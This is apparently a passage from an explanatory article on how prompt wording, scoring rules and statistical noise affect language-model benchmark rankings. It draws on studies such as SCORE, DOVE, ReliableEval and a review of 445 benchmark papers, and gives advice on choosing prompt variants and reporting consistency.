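The clearest evidence against a metric is a shortcut that scores well, such as a copy of an earlier picture scoring higher than the correct next one. If the system is brittle when prompts are reworded, the metric may still have scored every answer correctly. In that case, the weakness is the leaderboard's choice of prompts, since one wording can't represent all the ways people might ask.

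A scoring rule can score answers wrongly when a change of prompt alters how a model writes them. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. The average Spearman correlation was only 0.25 on the four benchmarks where an exact-match rule graded free-form answers, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. The researchers attribute the difference to output format, because HELM's prompts include solved examples and theirs did not. Without an example to imitate, a model may give the right answer in a form that the rule rejects. The comparison is rough because only three models appeared in both datasets.

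Noise is most likely to change a ranking when scores are close. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that once a benchmark no longer separates models well, the remaining gaps between their scores may be no larger than the effects of prompt choice and statistical uncertainty.

Several of these causes can operate at once. Regrading the saved answers is a sensible first step because it needs no new runs. If people also find that correct answers have become wrong, repeating the original prompts shows how much of the change would have happened even with the same prompts.

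### When consistency is the wrong standard

A model can be consistent and usually wrong. In *SCORE*, an NVIDIA study, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models under changes of prompt, option order and random seed, which sets the random choices a model makes as it writes. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen-2 7B gave matching answers in 92.5% of comparisons between seeds, the highest of the nine, but its accuracy was 44.6%. When the prompt changed, its answers matched in 49.1% of comparisons.

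Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats its wrong answers is arguably preferable. Its behaviour is easier to predict, which helps a developer find and fix faults. But differing answers warn a user who asks twice that something is wrong, while a repeated mistake doesn't, so which model is better depends on whether anyone will check the answers.

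Consistency is also the wrong goal for some tasks. A simulated survey respondent should change its answers about as often as people do, and someone who repeatedly asks for film recommendations may want different films each time.

Badly written prompt variants can invalidate a consistency test. One of the ten prompts in SCORE sharply lowered every model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. It told the model to reply with only a single letter, then to conclude with a sentence naming the best answer. Nalbandyan and colleagues' software normally looks for that sentence, so a model that followed the first instruction may have received no credit for a correct letter. The prompt also discouraged models from working through the problem. The researchers called the result curious and left the prompt out of their later analysis.

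*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of model answers to more than 6,500 variants of each question. The model OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. This range exaggerates what a user would see, because one of the changes placed the correct option first in every question, as in the MMLU test that made A correct every time. A model that favours the first option would do far better on that variant than on others.

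Some faulty prompt variants have little effect on a ranking that averages over many. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used a language model to write hundreds of versions of each task's instructions. People judged 90% of the versions valid on one benchmark and 84% on another. Removing the invalid ones barely changed the rankings by average or best performance, except on one task, where the benchmark's own scoring program seems to have contained an error. However, a claim that a model fails on a particular wording still depends on that wording being valid.

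### What 445 benchmark papers reported

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how often researchers make such checks. Their 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and were published at six leading conferences up to 2024.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used exact matching for at least some scoring | 81.3% |
| Used only exact matching | 40.7% |
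| Used an AI judge for at least some scoring | 17.1% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

The last figure means that readers of most of these papers could not tell from the published results whether a small lead was noise. The popularity of exact matching is a less direct warning, because exact matching works well when the answer is the letter of a multiple-choice option. The standard for validity evidence was also fairly low, since authors' suggestions that their design captured what users want counted as evidence.

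These percentages describe what authors reported, and a paper that omits a check may still present a sound benchmark. For most papers, the figures also depend on one main reviewer's reading. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed moderately (average kappa 0.52). The review does not cover leaderboards that companies published outside these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for designing benchmarks:

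1. Define the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score, and check any software that extracts answers.
3. Choose representative questions and include variations to which models are known to be sensitive.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Test whether models saw the questions in training.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models.
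7. Analyse errors to see whether something other than the intended ability causes them.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

They applied this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged the test generally valid for school mathematics. They wanted more clarity where people treat it as a measure of general logical reasoning, and recommended adding reworded questions.

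### Best prompt or average prompt

Anyone who runs a leaderboard that tests many wordings must choose how to summarise the results. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open models of the time on a benchmark of simple language tasks, and fewer of them on a benchmark of harder reasoning problems. They measured how well the rankings from different instructions agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the fifteen harder ones.

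They proposed three summaries:

best = highest accuracy with any one instruction

average = mean accuracy over all instructions

combined = best × (1 − (best − average)).

On a task that asked for rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first with a best score of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's combined score was therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A steadier model with a best score of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would have a combined score of 0.48. It would rank below Falcon on best performance but above it on the other two measures.

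Each summary suits a different use. The best score is relevant to a developer who builds one fixed instruction into a product, because the developer can search for the instruction that works best. The average gives a fairer picture of how a model handles unfamiliar phrasing. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the combined score for a platform such as a general chatbot, which needs both high peak performance and stability.

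The best score needs a separate check because luck tends to inflate it. Suppose 200 instructions all have a true accuracy of 50% and a tester tries each on 100 different questions. The highest observed score would be about 64% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the chosen instruction on new examples.

### How many prompts are enough

Averaging over several wordings also improves reliability. In the earlier example, where wording added an error with a standard deviation of 6 points, averaging four wordings with independent errors reduces the error variance from 36 to 9. Reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.88 (64/73), and the highest possible correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

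Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a method for deciding how many variants to test:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error and how often the result may exceed it. They suggest 0.01, or one percentage point, and 10% of the time.
2. Define the allowed changes, such as different instructions, labels or spacing.
3. Run a reference model on a large number of variants, N, and treat its average over all of them as the true value. They set N to 100.
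4. Draw many smaller sets of n variants and measure how far each set's average falls from the true value. Find the smallest n that keeps the error within the limit, and make the same check for the variance.
5. Run every model on n randomly chosen variants and report the spread of its scores.

For the average, the rule for the smallest sufficient number is

n* = smallest n for which the 95th percentile of |average over n − average over N| ≤ 0.01.

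The 95th percentile lets only 5% of sets exceed the limit, so the rule is stricter than the stated 10%.

Suppose the reference model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between variants and the errors of the averages are roughly normal. Drawing from the 100 tested variants gives an n* of 39. But if those 100 are meant to represent a much larger set of possible prompts, keeping the error within one point requires about 62 variants. The first number is lower because 39 variants are already more than a third of those used to calculate the "true" average. The number of tested variants, N, therefore needs to be much larger than n*.

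The limit also applies to each model separately. Two averages could each be a point off in opposite directions, so a one-point lead would still be uncertain. Running every model on the same variants helps because any error they share cancels out.

Lior and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The models' score ranges often overlapped, and the researchers conclude that someone could often pick a prompt to support a particular ranking. Overlap alone doesn't show this. If model X scores 70, 75 and 80 on three prompts and model Y scores 68, 73 and 78, their ranges overlap but X scores higher on every prompt. A leaderboard should also report how often each model outscores the others on the same prompt.

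The main obstacle is the computation required, since testing 62 variants takes 62 times as many answers as testing one. Habba and colleagues needed about 5,000 hours of graphics-processor time to build their dataset of 250 million answers from five models with no more than 8 billion parameters each. They estimate that the same work would cost over $25,000 on rented computers. Lior and colleagues reduce the computation needed to choose n* by using a smaller reference model, and found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper estimate for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

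A leaderboard that reports only average performance across prompts can use a method that takes less compute. To test OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen instruction, scored the whole set, and repeated the process 20 times. Even a single pass gives an unbiased estimate of the average with the same compute as an ordinary run, though it can't identify the best prompt or show how often answers change.

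### An accuracy range and a consistency rate

SCORE reports two measures of stability. The accuracy range runs from a model's lowest score to its highest across the test conditions. The consistency rate is the same pairwise agreement that Elazar and colleagues measured.

On AGIEval, a set of questions from standardized exams, ranking the nine models from narrowest accuracy range to widest gives the same order as ranking them from highest consistency rate to lowest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two rankings are essentially unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.22. Yi-1.5 34B had the narrowest accuracy range on MATH, from 52.7 to 54.7%, but only 49.4% of its pairs of answers matched.

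The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can take almost any value, so two wrong answers rarely match. A model that often fails therefore gets a low consistency rate, even if its accuracy hardly changes. Wrong answers match more often on multiple-choice questions with five options.

Consistency tracks average accuracy more closely. On each of AGIEval and MMLU-Pro, the two rankings order only three of the 36 pairs of models differently, for a tau of 0.83. But models with similar consistency can differ greatly in accuracy. When Nalbandyan and colleagues changed the option order on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3 70B both had consistency rates of about 76%, but their average accuracies were 67.0% and 57.5%.

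### What leaderboards report and how people use them

Some public rankings include a measure of consistency. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* sorts models by average consistency rate and also shows the average, lowest and highest accuracy on each dataset. As of October 2025 it listed six models, all from 2024, and sorting them by average accuracy would have given the same order. HELM has a robustness score, but Nalbandyan and colleagues point out that it covers only a limited range of edits. Kelly and colleagues report family pass⁴, which allows no wrong answers within a family of prompts, for the 18 models they tested on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam.

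Many widely used rankings don't test different wordings of the same task. MTEB uses one instruction per task, and Artificial Analysis repeats some questions but keeps the wording fixed. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, released in 2024, also used a single score per dataset.

Users of Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, write their own prompts. The phrasing therefore varies widely, but the votes don't show whether a model would answer the same request consistently. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of the site's votes from 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, and model rankings varied between topics. More than 1,000 prompts were plain greetings, and voters chose a winner for 79% of them, compared with 72.5% over all votes. Many of those choices were probably arbitrary, but greetings were too few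 to affect the overall ranking much.

How much a change in rank order matters depends on how people use the ranking. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, seven of whom chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. The paper reports that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. That claim seems too strong, because five of them had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them to narrow down their options. Seven wanted leaderboards to show the cost of each model, five wanted scores for separate tasks, and some asked for confidence intervals.

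Someone who uses a ranking to draw up a shortlist loses little when two neighbouring models swap places, but a larger error could exclude a good model. In the image-question tests by Rosenthal and colleagues, a single change of format moved LLaVA-OV between first place and second-lowest, so a shortlist based on the format where it ranked lower would have left it out.
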